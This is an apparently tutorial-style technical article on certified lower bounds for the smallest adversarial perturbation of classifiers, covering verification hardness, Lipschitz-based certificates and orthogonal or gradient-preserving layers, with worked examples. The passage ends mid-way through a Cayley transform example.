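# Certified lower bounds on the smallest adversarial perturbation from Lipschitz-constrained and unitary-gradient networks

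## The smallest perturbation that changes a classification, and how it can be found or bounded

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a machine-learning classifier's input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the classifier assign the input to a different class. According to the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), Battista Biggio and co-workers first studied such changes as a security problem, and Christian Szegedy and co-workers found them independently in deep image classifiers. Since then, some researchers have built algorithms that find these perturbations, while others have looked for proofs that none exists within a stated distance of a given input. Such a proven distance is called a certified radius, and it is a lower bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the class.

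Computing a certified radius for an already trained classifier usually takes a lot of computation. Lipschitz-constrained networks avoid most of it because their layers keep the class scores from changing faster than a known rate as the input changes. A single evaluation of the network (a forward pass) then gives both the prediction and the radius. This radius can still be much smaller than the smallest perturbation that changes the classification. Unitary-gradient networks are meant to close that gap by holding the rate of change at exactly 1, where other designs only cap it. Either constraint restricts what the network can learn, which reduces its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

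### Scores, boundary and distance

A classifier for C classes is a function f that takes an input x, a list of n numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and returns C scores f₁(x), …, f_C(x). The predicted class is the one with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. In a neural network, f is a chain of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

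Take an input x whose predicted class is l. The minimal adversarial perturbation is the δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f_j(x + δ) ≥ f_l(x + δ) for some class j ≠ l,

where ‖δ‖ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²) is the Euclidean norm. The minimum value, d(x), is the distance from x to the decision boundary. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, gave an early version of this definition for two classes. With more classes the problem splits up: for each rival class j, find the nearest point at which f_j catches up with f_l, then keep the shortest of these C − 1 distances. With two classes one can subtract one score from the other and work with a single function, whose sign gives the class and whose zeros form the boundary.

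This formulation ignores that pixel values in real images lie between 0 and 1 and usually take one of 256 levels, so it allows perturbations δ that do not produce a valid image. In his doctoral thesis, *Methods for Certifiable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Brau omits these constraints and points out that this is safe. Adding constraints cannot shorten the smallest perturbation, so the unconstrained distance is a lower bound on the constrained one.

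### The one easy case

For a linear classifier with two classes, f(x) = wᵀx + b, the distance has a closed formula. Adding δ to the input changes the score by wᵀδ, which is at most ‖w‖ ‖δ‖ in size and reaches that maximum when δ points along w or directly against it. To cancel a score of wᵀx + b, the perturbation therefore needs a length of

d(x) = |wᵀx + b| / ‖w‖.

Let w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (2, 1). The score w·x + b is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5 and the length of w is 5, so the distance from x to the decision boundary is 5/5 = 1. The minimal perturbation is (−0.6, −0.8), which moves x to (1.4, 0.2), where the score is 4.2 + 0.8 − 5 = 0. Reaching the boundary by changing only the second coordinate would take a step of 1.25.

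Multiplying w and b by ten raises the score at x to 50 but doesn't move the boundary, so the distance is still 1. A high score alone is therefore no evidence of a distant boundary; it has to be divided by the slope. The distance also depends on the norm, so radii in different norms are not comparable. If the size of a perturbation is its largest coordinate in absolute value (the ℓ∞ norm), the denominator becomes |3| + |4| = 7 and the distance drops to about 0.71.

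Fawzi et al. showed that a linear classifier can be perfectly accurate even when a small perturbation is enough to change its output. In their toy task, each √d × √d pixel image contains one vertical or one horizontal line. They add a small constant a to every pixel of the vertical-line images and subtract it from every pixel of the horizontal-line images. A linear classifier that sums the pixels gets every image right because the constant differs between the classes, but each image is only √d·a from the decision boundary. For four pixels and a = 0.05, that distance is 0.1, a change that is hard to see. No linear classifier with perfect accuracy on this task has a larger average distance. A quadratic classifier can instead detect the direction of the line, and fooling it requires visibly altering the line.

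Fawzi and colleagues also proved that linear classifiers tolerate random noise better than adversarial perturbations by a factor proportional to √d. For a 32 × 32 colour image, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55, so testing with random noise gives very little information about the worst case.

### Why the general problem is hard

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each pattern of active (positive input) and inactive ReLUs corresponds to one region of the input space, where the network is a single linear function. Finding a point on the decision boundary within one region is a routine convex problem, but a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ regions.

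In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented a solver that branches on a ReLU only when it has to, and claimed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but no known algorithm always finds one in time polynomial in the problem's size. Their proof translates 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a network. Each input stands for a true-or-false variable, small groups of ReLUs compute NOT and OR, and the output counts the satisfied clauses. The output can therefore reach the total number of clauses exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

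Sälzer and Lange showed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) that the proof had gaps. Network inputs are real numbers, and the component meant to admit only values near 0 and 1 also admitted values in between. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with one that uses two ReLUs to compute |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. (Katz and his co-authors repaired this part separately in an extended version.) The corrected proof also shows that the difficulty lies in guessing which ReLUs are active, and that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. Without that limit, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer and one output.

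Those results concern input regions with flat sides, such as a box in which each pixel may move by at most ε. A Euclidean ball has no flat sides, but it is covered by a theorem in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024). For any input region that contains an open set, deciding whether the output stays below a threshold throughout the region is coNP-hard, even with one hidden layer. Finding a counterexample is the NP problem, and proving that none exists is its coNP counterpart. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) reports that the coNP problem is already coNP-complete for ReLU networks four units wide. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) studies a closely related question, whether a ReLU network has a positive output anywhere. It proves that plain enumeration, whose running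 time is exponential in the input dimension, is essentially the best possible method, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely held conjecture that 3SAT has no sub-exponential algorithm.

These statements concern the worst case, and verification is easier in practice. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ (roughly 10⁹⁰) branches, but the proofs were feasible because most branches never came up. Even so, a single input could take a few hours. Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2017, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that verification is now difficult for networks with more than a few million neurons.

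### Bounds from above and from below

When the exact distance d(x) is too hard to compute, it can still be bounded from above and below. An attack is an algorithm that searches for a perturbation that changes the class, typically by following the gradient of the scores. The size of any perturbation it finds is an upper bound on d(x), but the search may have missed a smaller one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, warn that attacks "sometimes drastically overestimate" the minimum. Accurate attacks also take a lot of computation to run while a system is in use. Brau puts them at between 20 and 20,000 forward and backward passes per input, and he found no general theory that bounds their error.

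A certificate gives a lower bound on the distance. In the linear example above, suppose an attack that may change only the second coordinate finds a perturbation of size 1.25, which is an upper bound. Suppose also that the analyst can prove only that the slope is at most 10, when it is actually 5. The score of 5 then guarantees a radius of 5/10 = 0.5. The true distance of 1 lies between the two bounds.

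*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compares quickly computed lower bounds with the true minimum on networks small enough for Reluplex to solve exactly. One of its methods replaces every ReLU whose state is uncertain with two parallel lines that enclose it. If the input y to a ReLU can lie anywhere between −1 and 3, for example, its output lies between 0.75y and 0.75(y + 1), and such linear bounds are easy to propagate through the remaining layers. The certified radii were smaller than the true minimum by a factor of two to three, and computing them was more than 10,000 times faster. The paper also proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of about ln n of the true minimum for every ReLU network with n neurons. For 10,000 neurons ln n is about 9, though the theorem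 is asymptotic and covers only the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes). The theorem doesn't rule out training particular networks for which a quickly computed bound is tight, which is what Lipschitz-constrained designs try to do.

A safety system might refuse to act on any prediction whose certified radius is below some threshold. Brau notes that if the bound is loose, the system will reject many safe inputs.

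### Four approaches

| Approach | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Nothing formal | Running attacks throughout training |
| Formal verification | An exact answer if complete; a valid but possibly inconclusive one if incomplete | A separate solver run for each input, exponential in the worst case if complete |
| Randomised smoothing | A radius that holds with a chosen level of confidence | Many forward passes per input |
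| Lipschitz-constrained networks | A radius that holds with certainty, given a valid Lipschitz constant | Constrained training and some loss of accuracy; one forward pass per input |

Adversarial training runs an attack on the training inputs and fits the network to the perturbed versions. The attack only approximates the worst perturbation, so training minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, and the trained network's robustness can be tested only against known attacks. Adversarial training can also require very large amounts of data and computation. The strongest such model that Brau and colleagues cite, published in 2024, used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

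Formal verification analyzes a network without changing it or making it more robust. A complete verifier either proves that no perturbation of size ε changes the class or produces one that does. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the choice that the hardness results force between branching that is exponential in the worst case and a polynomial relaxation that sometimes returns "unknown".

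Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the majority vote. If the top two classes have vote shares p_A and p_B, the certified radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. The exact shares can't be computed for a deep network, so they have to be estimated by sampling, which makes the guarantee probabilistic. Higher confidence requires more passes through the network.

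Lipschitz-constrained networks limit how fast scores can change as the input changes. As with a linear classifier, this rate is needed to convert a score into a distance. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can amplify the distance between two inputs. If the constant is known, dividing the margin (the highest score minus the second highest) by a fixed multiple of it gives a certified radius. In an example from Brau and colleagues, a standard 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 image, which a perturbation of about 0.07 can reduce to zero. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

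### Robust, certifiable, correct

A classifier is robust at an input if no perturbation up to the stated size changes its prediction. It is certifiable if we can compute whether this holds. Neither property implies the other. An adversarially trained network may resist every perturbation of the relevant size without any practical way to prove it. For the pixel-adding classifier of Fawzi and colleagues, a one-line formula gives the exact size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, but that size is tiny.

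A certificate also doesn't show that the predicted label is correct. If a network misclassifies an image of a cat as a dog with a certified radius of 0.8, it provably classifies every image within 0.8 of that one as a dog too. A classifier that returns the same class for every input has an unlimited radius everywhere but is useless, so researchers report accuracy and radius together.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the classifier gets right. Certified robust accuracy at ε is the share that it gets right and that also have a certified radius of at least ε. Consider five test inputs, and suppose for once that the true distances are known:

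| Input | Prediction | Certified radius | True distance | Smallest perturbation an attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | correct | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 3 | correct | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 4 | correct | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | wrong | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Clean accuracy is 4/5, or 80%. Certified robust accuracy counts only inputs that are both correctly classified and certified at ε. It is 60% at ε = 0.25 (inputs 1, 2 and 3), 40% at ε = 0.5 (inputs 1 and 2), and zero at ε = 1. Input 5 has the largest radius but is not counted because it is misclassified.

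The true robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 is 60%, which includes input 3 because it is safe at that distance, although its certificate is too weak to prove it. The attack gives an estimate of 80% because it misses the perturbation of size 0.2 that changes the classification of input 4. A tighter bound would certify input 3 without changing the classifier's decisions, but input 4 is close to the decision boundary, so only a different classifier could make it robust.

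## Why a bounded gradient gives a certified radius

Unlike a linear classifier's gradient, a neural network's gradient changes from one input to the next, but an upper limit on its size still gives a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. If the gap between two scores is 0.7 and can shrink by at most 1 per unit of distance, the input has to move at least 0.7 units before the scores tie.

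### The Lipschitz constant and the gradient

A function f is L-Lipschitz if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

The smallest L that works is its Lipschitz constant. This definition needs no derivatives, but for a differentiable function with one output there is a direct link to the gradient. Move in a straight line from x to x + δ and add up the changes on the way:

f(x + δ) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x + tδ) · δ dt.

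The integrand never exceeds ‖∇f‖ ‖δ‖, so the total change is at most ‖δ‖ times the largest gradient norm on the path. No smaller constant bounds every change, because a tiny step along the gradient where f is steepest changes f at almost exactly that rate. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest gradient norm anywhere in the domain. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, state this as a lemma for convex domains, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. The result also holds for functions made of smooth pieces, such as ReLU networks, even though the gradient doesn't exist at their kinks. For a function with several outputs, such as the full list of class scores, the largest singular value of the Jacobian (the matrix of all partial derivatives) replaces the gradient norm.

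If perturbations are measured in the ℓp norm, the gradient has to be measured in the conjugate norm ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The Euclidean norm is its own conjugate, and the conjugate of ℓ∞ is ℓ1. This is why the weights (3, 4) gave a slope of 5 for Euclidean perturbations and 7 for ℓ∞ ones.

"Lipschitz classifier" is shorthand for a classifier whose score function is Lipschitz. The predicted class itself cannot be Lipschitz because it jumps at the decision boundary, and, as Brau and colleagues point out, a function that jumps has no Lipschitz constant.

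### From margin to radius

Let F be the score function, L its Lipschitz constant with the ℓp norm on both inputs and scores, and M the margin at x. The certificate theorem guarantees that no perturbation shorter than

M / (L · 2^(1/q))

changes the predicted class. The factor 2^(1/q) is the q-th root of 2, which is √2 in the Euclidean case. The proof takes four steps. Call the predicted class y, pick any rival j, and let a perturbation δ lower y's score by a and raise j's score by b.

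1. The rival catches up only if a + b is at least the gap between the two scores, and that gap is at least M.
2. Because F is L-Lipschitz, the list of all score changes has ℓp length at most L‖δ‖. Two entries of the list can't be longer than the whole list, so |a|^p + |b|^p ≤ (L‖δ‖)^p.
3. Under that limit, a + b is largest when a and b are equal. Each is then L‖δ‖ / 2^(1/p), and their sum is 2^(1 − 1/p) · L‖δ‖, which equals 2^(1/q) · L‖δ‖.
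4. The rival can therefore catch up only if 2^(1/q) · L‖δ‖ ≥ M, which means that ‖δ‖ is at least the stated radius.

The factor is √2 because the smallest ℓ2 change that closes a gap between two scores lowers one and raises the other by the same amount. The factor is 1 for ℓ1 perturbations and 2 for ℓ∞ perturbations, since in the ℓ∞ case every score can change by the full L‖δ‖ at once. Two classes may tie at exactly the stated distance, so the guarantee covers only shorter perturbations.

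In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) gave what they called the first formal guarantees specific to each input. They applied the integral above to the difference between two scores and divided that difference by its largest gradient norm near x. For linear classifiers, their bound equals the true distance. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) treated the network as one function with many outputs and proved the √2 version. An appendix to *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) contains the proof for a general p-norm.

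### Three divisors for the same margin

The √2 applies when the whole score vector has a known Lipschitz constant. Some designs instead control each score separately, or control the differences between scores, and the divisor changes accordingly. Suppose a classifier gives the scores 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, so that the margin is 0.7:

| What is 1-Lipschitz (Euclidean norm) | Fastest the gap between two scores can shrink | Certified radius |
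|---|---|---|
| The whole score vector | √2 | 0.7/√2 ≈ 0.495 |
| Each score separately | 2 | 0.7/2 = 0.35 |
| Each difference between two scores | 1 | 0.7/1 = 0.70 |

When only the individual scores are 1-Lipschitz, one score can fall at rate 1 while another rises at rate 1. For example, the scores x₁ and −x₁ each have Lipschitz constant 1, but their difference, 2x₁, has constant 2. The same factor of 2 appears in the radius for randomised smoothing. Brau and colleagues derive this radius by noting that the function Φ⁻¹ turns each smoothed vote share into a score with Lipschitz constant 1/σ. The difference between two such scores then has constant at most 2/σ, and dividing by 2/σ gives the factor σ/2.

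If we bound how fast each score difference can change, the theorem needs no extra factor. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) gives each pair of classes its own constant and uses the smallest ratio of score gap to constant as the radius. The class with the smallest ratio may not be the runner-up. In the example, the gap between the first and third scores is 1.8. If that difference could change at rate 3 while the difference between the top two could change only at rate 1, the third class would limit the radius to 1.8/3 = 0.6.

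These constants often come from the last layer of the network. If that layer is linear, with one row of weights w_i per class i, and the layers before it have a joint Lipschitz constant K, then the difference between scores y and j has a Lipschitz constant of at most K‖w_y − w_j‖. Tsuzuku and colleagues used this version in their experiments. For perpendicular weight rows of length 1, ‖w_y − w_j‖ is √2, which gives the same divisor as the first row of the table.

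The table doesn't rank the designs, because its rows describe different networks that happen to produce the same scores. A smaller divisor doesn't by itself give a larger radius, since rescaling the scores changes the margin and the divisor by the same factor. For example, if we multiply all the scores of a network whose score vector is 1-Lipschitz by 1/√2, they become about 1.485, 0.990 and 0.212. Every difference between scores is now 1-Lipschitz, so the divisor drops from √2 to 1, but the margin also drops from 0.7 to 0.495. The radius is still 0.495, and the decision boundary hasn't moved.

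The radius gets closer to the true distance only if the gap between the scores shrinks at the maximum rate all the way to the boundary, which unitary-gradient networks are designed to achieve. Fazlyab and colleagues note that common training losses enlarge this gap without necessarily moving the boundary away from the data, because the network can vary rapidly near the boundary.

### Multiplying the layers

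All of this assumes that L, or at least an upper bound on it, is available. The usual way to get a bound is the composition rule. If g has Lipschitz constant at most L₁ and f at most L₂, then

‖f(g(x)) − f(g(x′))‖ ≤ L₂ ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ L₁ ‖x − x′‖,

so the chain f(g(x)) has a constant of at most L₂L₁. If two functions are added, their constants add. A skip connection, which adds a layer's input back to its output, therefore gives at most 1 + L₁.

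The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, called the spectral norm. The bias doesn't affect it. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the constant of an ordinary ReLU network without skip connections is at most the product of the spectral norms of its weight matrices. This bound is quick to compute but usually far larger than the true constant.

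The product of the layers' spectral norms can be much larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Consider a two-layer network whose first layer multiplies x₁ by 3 and x₂ by 0.5, then applies ReLU to both results. The last layer multiplies the first result by 0.5 and the second by 3. Each matrix has spectral norm 3, so the composition rule gives a bound of 9. But neither coordinate is multiplied by 3 twice, so the scores are 1.5·max(x₁, 0) and 1.5·max(x₂, 0), and the true Lipschitz constant is 1.5. At the input (2, 1), the scores are 3 and 1.5, so the margin is 1.5. The true constant gives a certified radius of 1.5/(1.5·√2) ≈ 0.707, which in this case is the exact distance to the decision boundary. The product bound gives 1.5/(9·√2) ≈ 0.118, which is six times smaller.

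The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, and that every ReLU passes its input through. The errors multiply with depth. If each of ten layers makes the bound 1.5 times too large, the final bound is about 58 times too large.

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how loose the bound was for a small convolutional network trained in the usual way on 28 × 28 images. They estimated that the computed bound was 39.9 times the true Lipschitz constant. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the DeepFool attack needed a median perturbation of 0.97. The factor of 39.9 may be too high, because they could not compute the true constant and used the largest gradient they could find instead.

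They then trained the same network with a loss that penalises the computed bound when it is large relative to the margin. The estimated factor fell to 1.42 and the median certified radius rose to 1.02, larger than the perturbations that had made the ordinary network misclassify. So the looseness comes largely from the weights that ordinary training produces, and training with this penalty can remove much of it. It was harder to remove in a larger network. For a 16-layer residual network on SVHN, a dataset of photographed digits, the median certified radius was slightly above 0.029, and clean accuracy was 96.4%, compared with 98.3% with ordinary weight decay. A modified version reached a median above 0.08, but its accuracy fell to 86%.

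Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, gives more accurate bounds for the same weights, but only for small networks. Fazlyab and colleagues developed a faster method and proved that it improves on the product of layer constants. It uses the fact that activation functions such as ReLU never decrease. For example, ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2. The z/2 part is linear, so in the two-layer network it contributes half the norm of the matrices' product, or 0.75. Only the |z|/2 part needs the composition rule, and it contributes half of 9, or 4.5. The bound drops from 9 to 5.25, which is still well above 1.5.

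### Global and local bounds

A global Lipschitz constant must hold for every pair of inputs, including pairs far from the image being certified. Hein and Andriushchenko argued that this suits a good classifier poorly, because its scores should be nearly constant over large regions and change sharply between them. The sharp transitions determine the global constant, even though most inputs are in the flat regions.

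Their theorem therefore uses only gradients within some distance R of the input. The certified radius is the smaller of R and the score gap divided by the largest gradient norm of the score difference within R, and one can choose R to maximize this radius. Suppose two classes have a score gap of 1, and the gradient norm of their score difference is at most 0.5 within distance 1.5 but reaches 4 farther out. The global bound certifies a radius of 1/4 = 0.25. With R = 1.5, the local bound gives 1/0.5 = 2, but the certified radius is only 1.5 because the gradient bound holds only within that distance. In their experiments on kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer, the local bounds on the gradient norm were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

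For deeper networks, the exact local Lipschitz constant is NP-hard to compute in general. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposes an upper bound that is efficient to compute. The method computes a range for the input of every ReLU over all perturbations up to size ε. If a ReLU's input can't rise above zero, its output is always zero, so the method deletes its row from the matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it. The bound is the product of the spectral norms of the remaining matrices. Deleting rows or columns never increases a spectral norm, so this bound is never larger than the global one, which multiplies the spectral norms of the full matrices.

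In the two-layer network above, take the input (2, −1) and perturbations up to size 1. The second coordinate can't become positive, so the second ReLU stays off. The remaining factors are 3 in the first layer and 0.5 in the last, so the exact local Lipschitz constant is their product, 1.5. The scores are 3 and 0, so the local bound gives 3/(1.5·√2) ≈ 1.41, but the certified radius is capped at 1 because the local constant was computed only for perturbations up to that size. With the global product of 9, the certified radius would be 0.24.

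Huang and colleagues also trained networks to have more such units by capping each ReLU at a learned upper limit, beyond which its output is constant again. This let them remove more than 45% of rows and columns. In 2021 their best network reached a certified robust accuracy of 60.7% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 36/255 (about 0.14), higher than the Lipschitz-based methods they compared it with. However, the spectral norms must be recomputed for every input, whereas a global bound is computed only once for the whole network.

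Even an exact local constant would leave a gap between the certified radius and the smallest adversarial perturbation, because the bound applies the steepest slope in the neighbourhood to the entire path to the boundary. On their ordinary network, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that the perturbations DeepFool found were 1.82 times as large as the radius from the local constant. On an adversarially trained network, the factor was more than 2.4.

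### A large margin against a small slope

Lipschitz-constrained networks avoid the estimation problem by using layers whose constants are at most 1. The product of these constants is then at most 1 at any depth, and the same bound holds for every input. On the CIFAR-10 image from Brau and colleagues, a perturbation of about 0.07 reduces the margin of an ordinary 56-layer network (a ResNet-56) from 10.2 to zero, an average drop of about 146 per unit of distance. By the certificate theorem, that network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 10.2/(0.07·√2), or roughly 103.

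The 1-Lipschitz network's margin is only 0.34, one-thirtieth of the ResNet's. Dividing it by √2 gives a certified radius of about 0.24, more than three times the distance of 0.07 at which the ResNet's decision changes. The true difference is at least this large, because 0.07 is an upper bound on the ResNet's smallest adversarial perturbation and 0.24 is a lower bound on the 1-Lipschitz network's. These figures come from a single image, and the size of the difference will vary between inputs.

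## Layers that bound or preserve the gradient norm

A linear layer is 1-Lipschitz if no singular value of its weight matrix exceeds 1. The singular values are the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors along a particular set of perpendicular directions. Keeping them at or below 1 in every layer makes the certified radius valid, but the radius can still be far smaller than the smallest adversarial perturbation.

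The earlier two-layer ReLU network multiplies the two coordinates by 3 and 0.5, and then by 0.5 and 3. Dividing both matrices by 3 gives each the singular values 1 and 1/6, which makes the network 1-Lipschitz by construction. But the scores at the input (2, 1) shrink to 1/3 and 1/6, so the certified radius is (1/6)/√2 ≈ 0.118. The product bound gave the same radius before the rescaling, and the true distance is still 0.707.

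A stricter aim is to make every singular value equal to 1. A square matrix W with this property is orthogonal, meaning WᵀW = I, so Wx has the same length as x for every x. Orthogonal layers stretch all directions equally, so it no longer matters whether consecutive layers stretch the same direction most.

Layers that preserve the norm also keep gradients from shrinking during training. Training passes gradients backwards through the network, and each linear layer multiplies them by Wᵀ. If every layer shortens the gradient by 10%, only about 12% of its length is left after 20 layers, so the early layers learn slowly. The certified radius also becomes a looser lower bound, because a score with a short gradient changes more slowly than the Lipschitz bound of 1 allows.

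A layer that changes the number of coordinates has a rectangular weight matrix W. Luo and colleagues prove that such a matrix has Lipschitz constant 1 if WWᵀ = I or WᵀW = I. A layer that narrows the representation can satisfy WWᵀ = I, which preserves the length of every gradient during backpropagation. A layer that widens it can only satisfy WᵀW = I, which preserves the length of inputs but not of all gradients. For example, a layer that maps the number x to (0.6x, 0.8x) preserves length, but it backpropagates the gradient (0.8, −0.6) as 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. A network that must preserve every gradient can therefore never widen its representation. Even then, only the gradients of single scores are sure to have length 1. The gradients of score differences depend on the final layer, so unitary-gradient networks use a redesigned final layer.

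### Activation functions

Orthogonal weights alone are not enough, because the nonlinear function between the layers can shorten gradients too. Suppose a layer produces the values (−1, 2, −3, 1) and the gradient (6, 5, 4, 2), which has length 9, arrives from the layers above:

| Activation | Output | Gradient passed back | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (0, 2, 0, 1) | (0, 5, 0, 2) | 5.4 |
| Absolute value | (1, 2, 3, 1) | (−6, 5, −4, 2) | 9 |
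| MaxMin | (2, −1, 1, −3) | (5, 6, 2, 4) | 9 |
| GroupSort, one group of four | (2, 1, −1, −3) | (4, 6, 2, 5) | 9 |

ReLU, the absolute value, GroupSort and MaxMin are all 1-Lipschitz, but only ReLU reduces the gradient norm, because it sets the gradient entries of inactive units to zero. The absolute value preserves the norm because it changes only the signs of the entries. GroupSort divides the values into groups and sorts each group in descending order, which preserves the norm because it only reorders the gradient entries. MaxMin is GroupSort with groups of two.

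Losing gradient norm also restricts what a network can represent. The absolute value of x is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). To compute it, a first layer turns x into (x, −x) and a second layer adds the two results. Each layer has spectral norm √2, and scaling both down to norm 1 leaves |x|/2, whose slope is half of what the constraint allows. Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Anil, Lucas and Grosse that no plain stack of norm-constrained ReLU layers can represent the absolute value while preserving the gradient norm. Anil, Lucas and Grosse also show that norm-constrained GroupSort networks can approximate any Lipschitz function with one output, but that proof uses the ℓ∞ norm and doesn't carry over directly to the Euclidean norm used for most certificates.

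Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use a variant called β-Abs, which takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. With β = 0.5 it is as expressive as MaxMin. For example, rotating the pair (−1, 2) by 45° gives (−3, 1)/√2. Taking the absolute value of the first entry gives (3, 1)/√2, and rotating back gives (2, −1), which is the sorted pair. Orthogonal layers on either side can absorb both rotations. In their experiments, β = 0.75 worked slightly better than 0.5 or 1.

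Pooling and normalisation must also satisfy the constraint. LipNeXt pools each channel by taking its Euclidean norm over all pixel positions, and the gradient of this norm has length 1 unless the whole channel is zero. Standard batch normalisation can amplify differences without a fixed limit because it divides by a standard deviation, which can be small. The software library *Orthogonium* replaces it with layers that only subtract a mean.

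### Penalising departures from orthogonality

Brau and colleagues sort the ways of constraining the weights by where the constraint acts: in the training loss, in the formula that produces the weights, or in the optimiser. Parseval networks, which Cisse and co-workers introduced in 2017, put it in the loss. For each weight matrix they add the penalty

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries (the Frobenius norm). The penalty is zero exactly when the columns of W are perpendicular and have length 1.

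On its own, gradient descent on this penalty quickly brings the singular values close to 1. With a suitable step size, each step turns a singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 over four steps. During training, though, the weights also follow the gradient of the classification loss, and they settle where the two gradients balance.

For example, suppose a layer has a single weight w, β = 1, and the classification loss falls by 0.2 for each unit increase in w because larger scores look more confident. The gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel where 2w(w² − 1) = 0.2, at w ≈ 1.05. Ten such layers multiply distances by about 1.6, so a certificate that assumes a constant of 1 would overstate the radius by about 60%.

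Running the penalty to convergence after every weight update would remove the error, but Brau and colleagues point out that this requires too much computation, so in practice the method runs only a few steps. The extension they describe for convolutions also loses the convergence guarantee. One can still certify such a network by computing the spectral norms after training and dividing by their product, as Tsuzuku and colleagues did with their own penalty. The Lipschitz constant is then measured, and it may be larger than hoped.

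### Computing the weights from free parameters

The second approach leaves the loss alone. The optimiser adjusts an unconstrained matrix θ, and the layer applies a weight matrix W computed from θ by a formula whose result always satisfies the constraint. Training differentiates through this formula, so ordinary gradient descent needs no change. For square layers, the main formulas are:

| Method | Weight matrix W | Singular values of W |
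|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | θ/‖θ‖, with ‖θ‖ the spectral norm | Largest is 1 |
| Björck iteration | Repeat θ ← θ(I + ½(I − θᵀθ)) | All approach 1 |
| Cayley transform | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, with A = θ − θᵀ | All 1 |
| Matrix exponential (SOC) | I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …, with A = θ − θᵀ | All 1 for the full series |
| Polar factor (LOT) | θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2) | All 1 |
| AOL | θD, with D diagonal and D_ii = (Σ_j abs(θᵀθ)_ij)^(−1/2) | At most 1 |
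| Block reflector (BRO) | I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ, with θ tall and narrow | All 1 |

**Spectral normalisation** divides a matrix θ by its largest singular value, which the power method estimates by repeatedly multiplying a vector by θ and θᵀ. The division makes the layer 1-Lipschitz but preserves the ratios between the singular values, as in the rescaled two-layer network.

**Björck iteration** uses the same update as a gradient step on the Parseval penalty, but repeats it inside the layer until the matrix is close to orthogonal, without interference from the classification loss. The matrix must start with a spectral norm of at most 1 and no zero singular values, since the iteration leaves those at zero. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) report in *Orthogonium* that 12 to 25 iterations suffice in practice.

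The **Cayley transform** starts from a skew-symmetric matrix, one that changes sign when transposed (Aᵀ = −A). Subtracting θᵀ from θ always produces one. Take the skew-symmetric matrix with entry 0.5:

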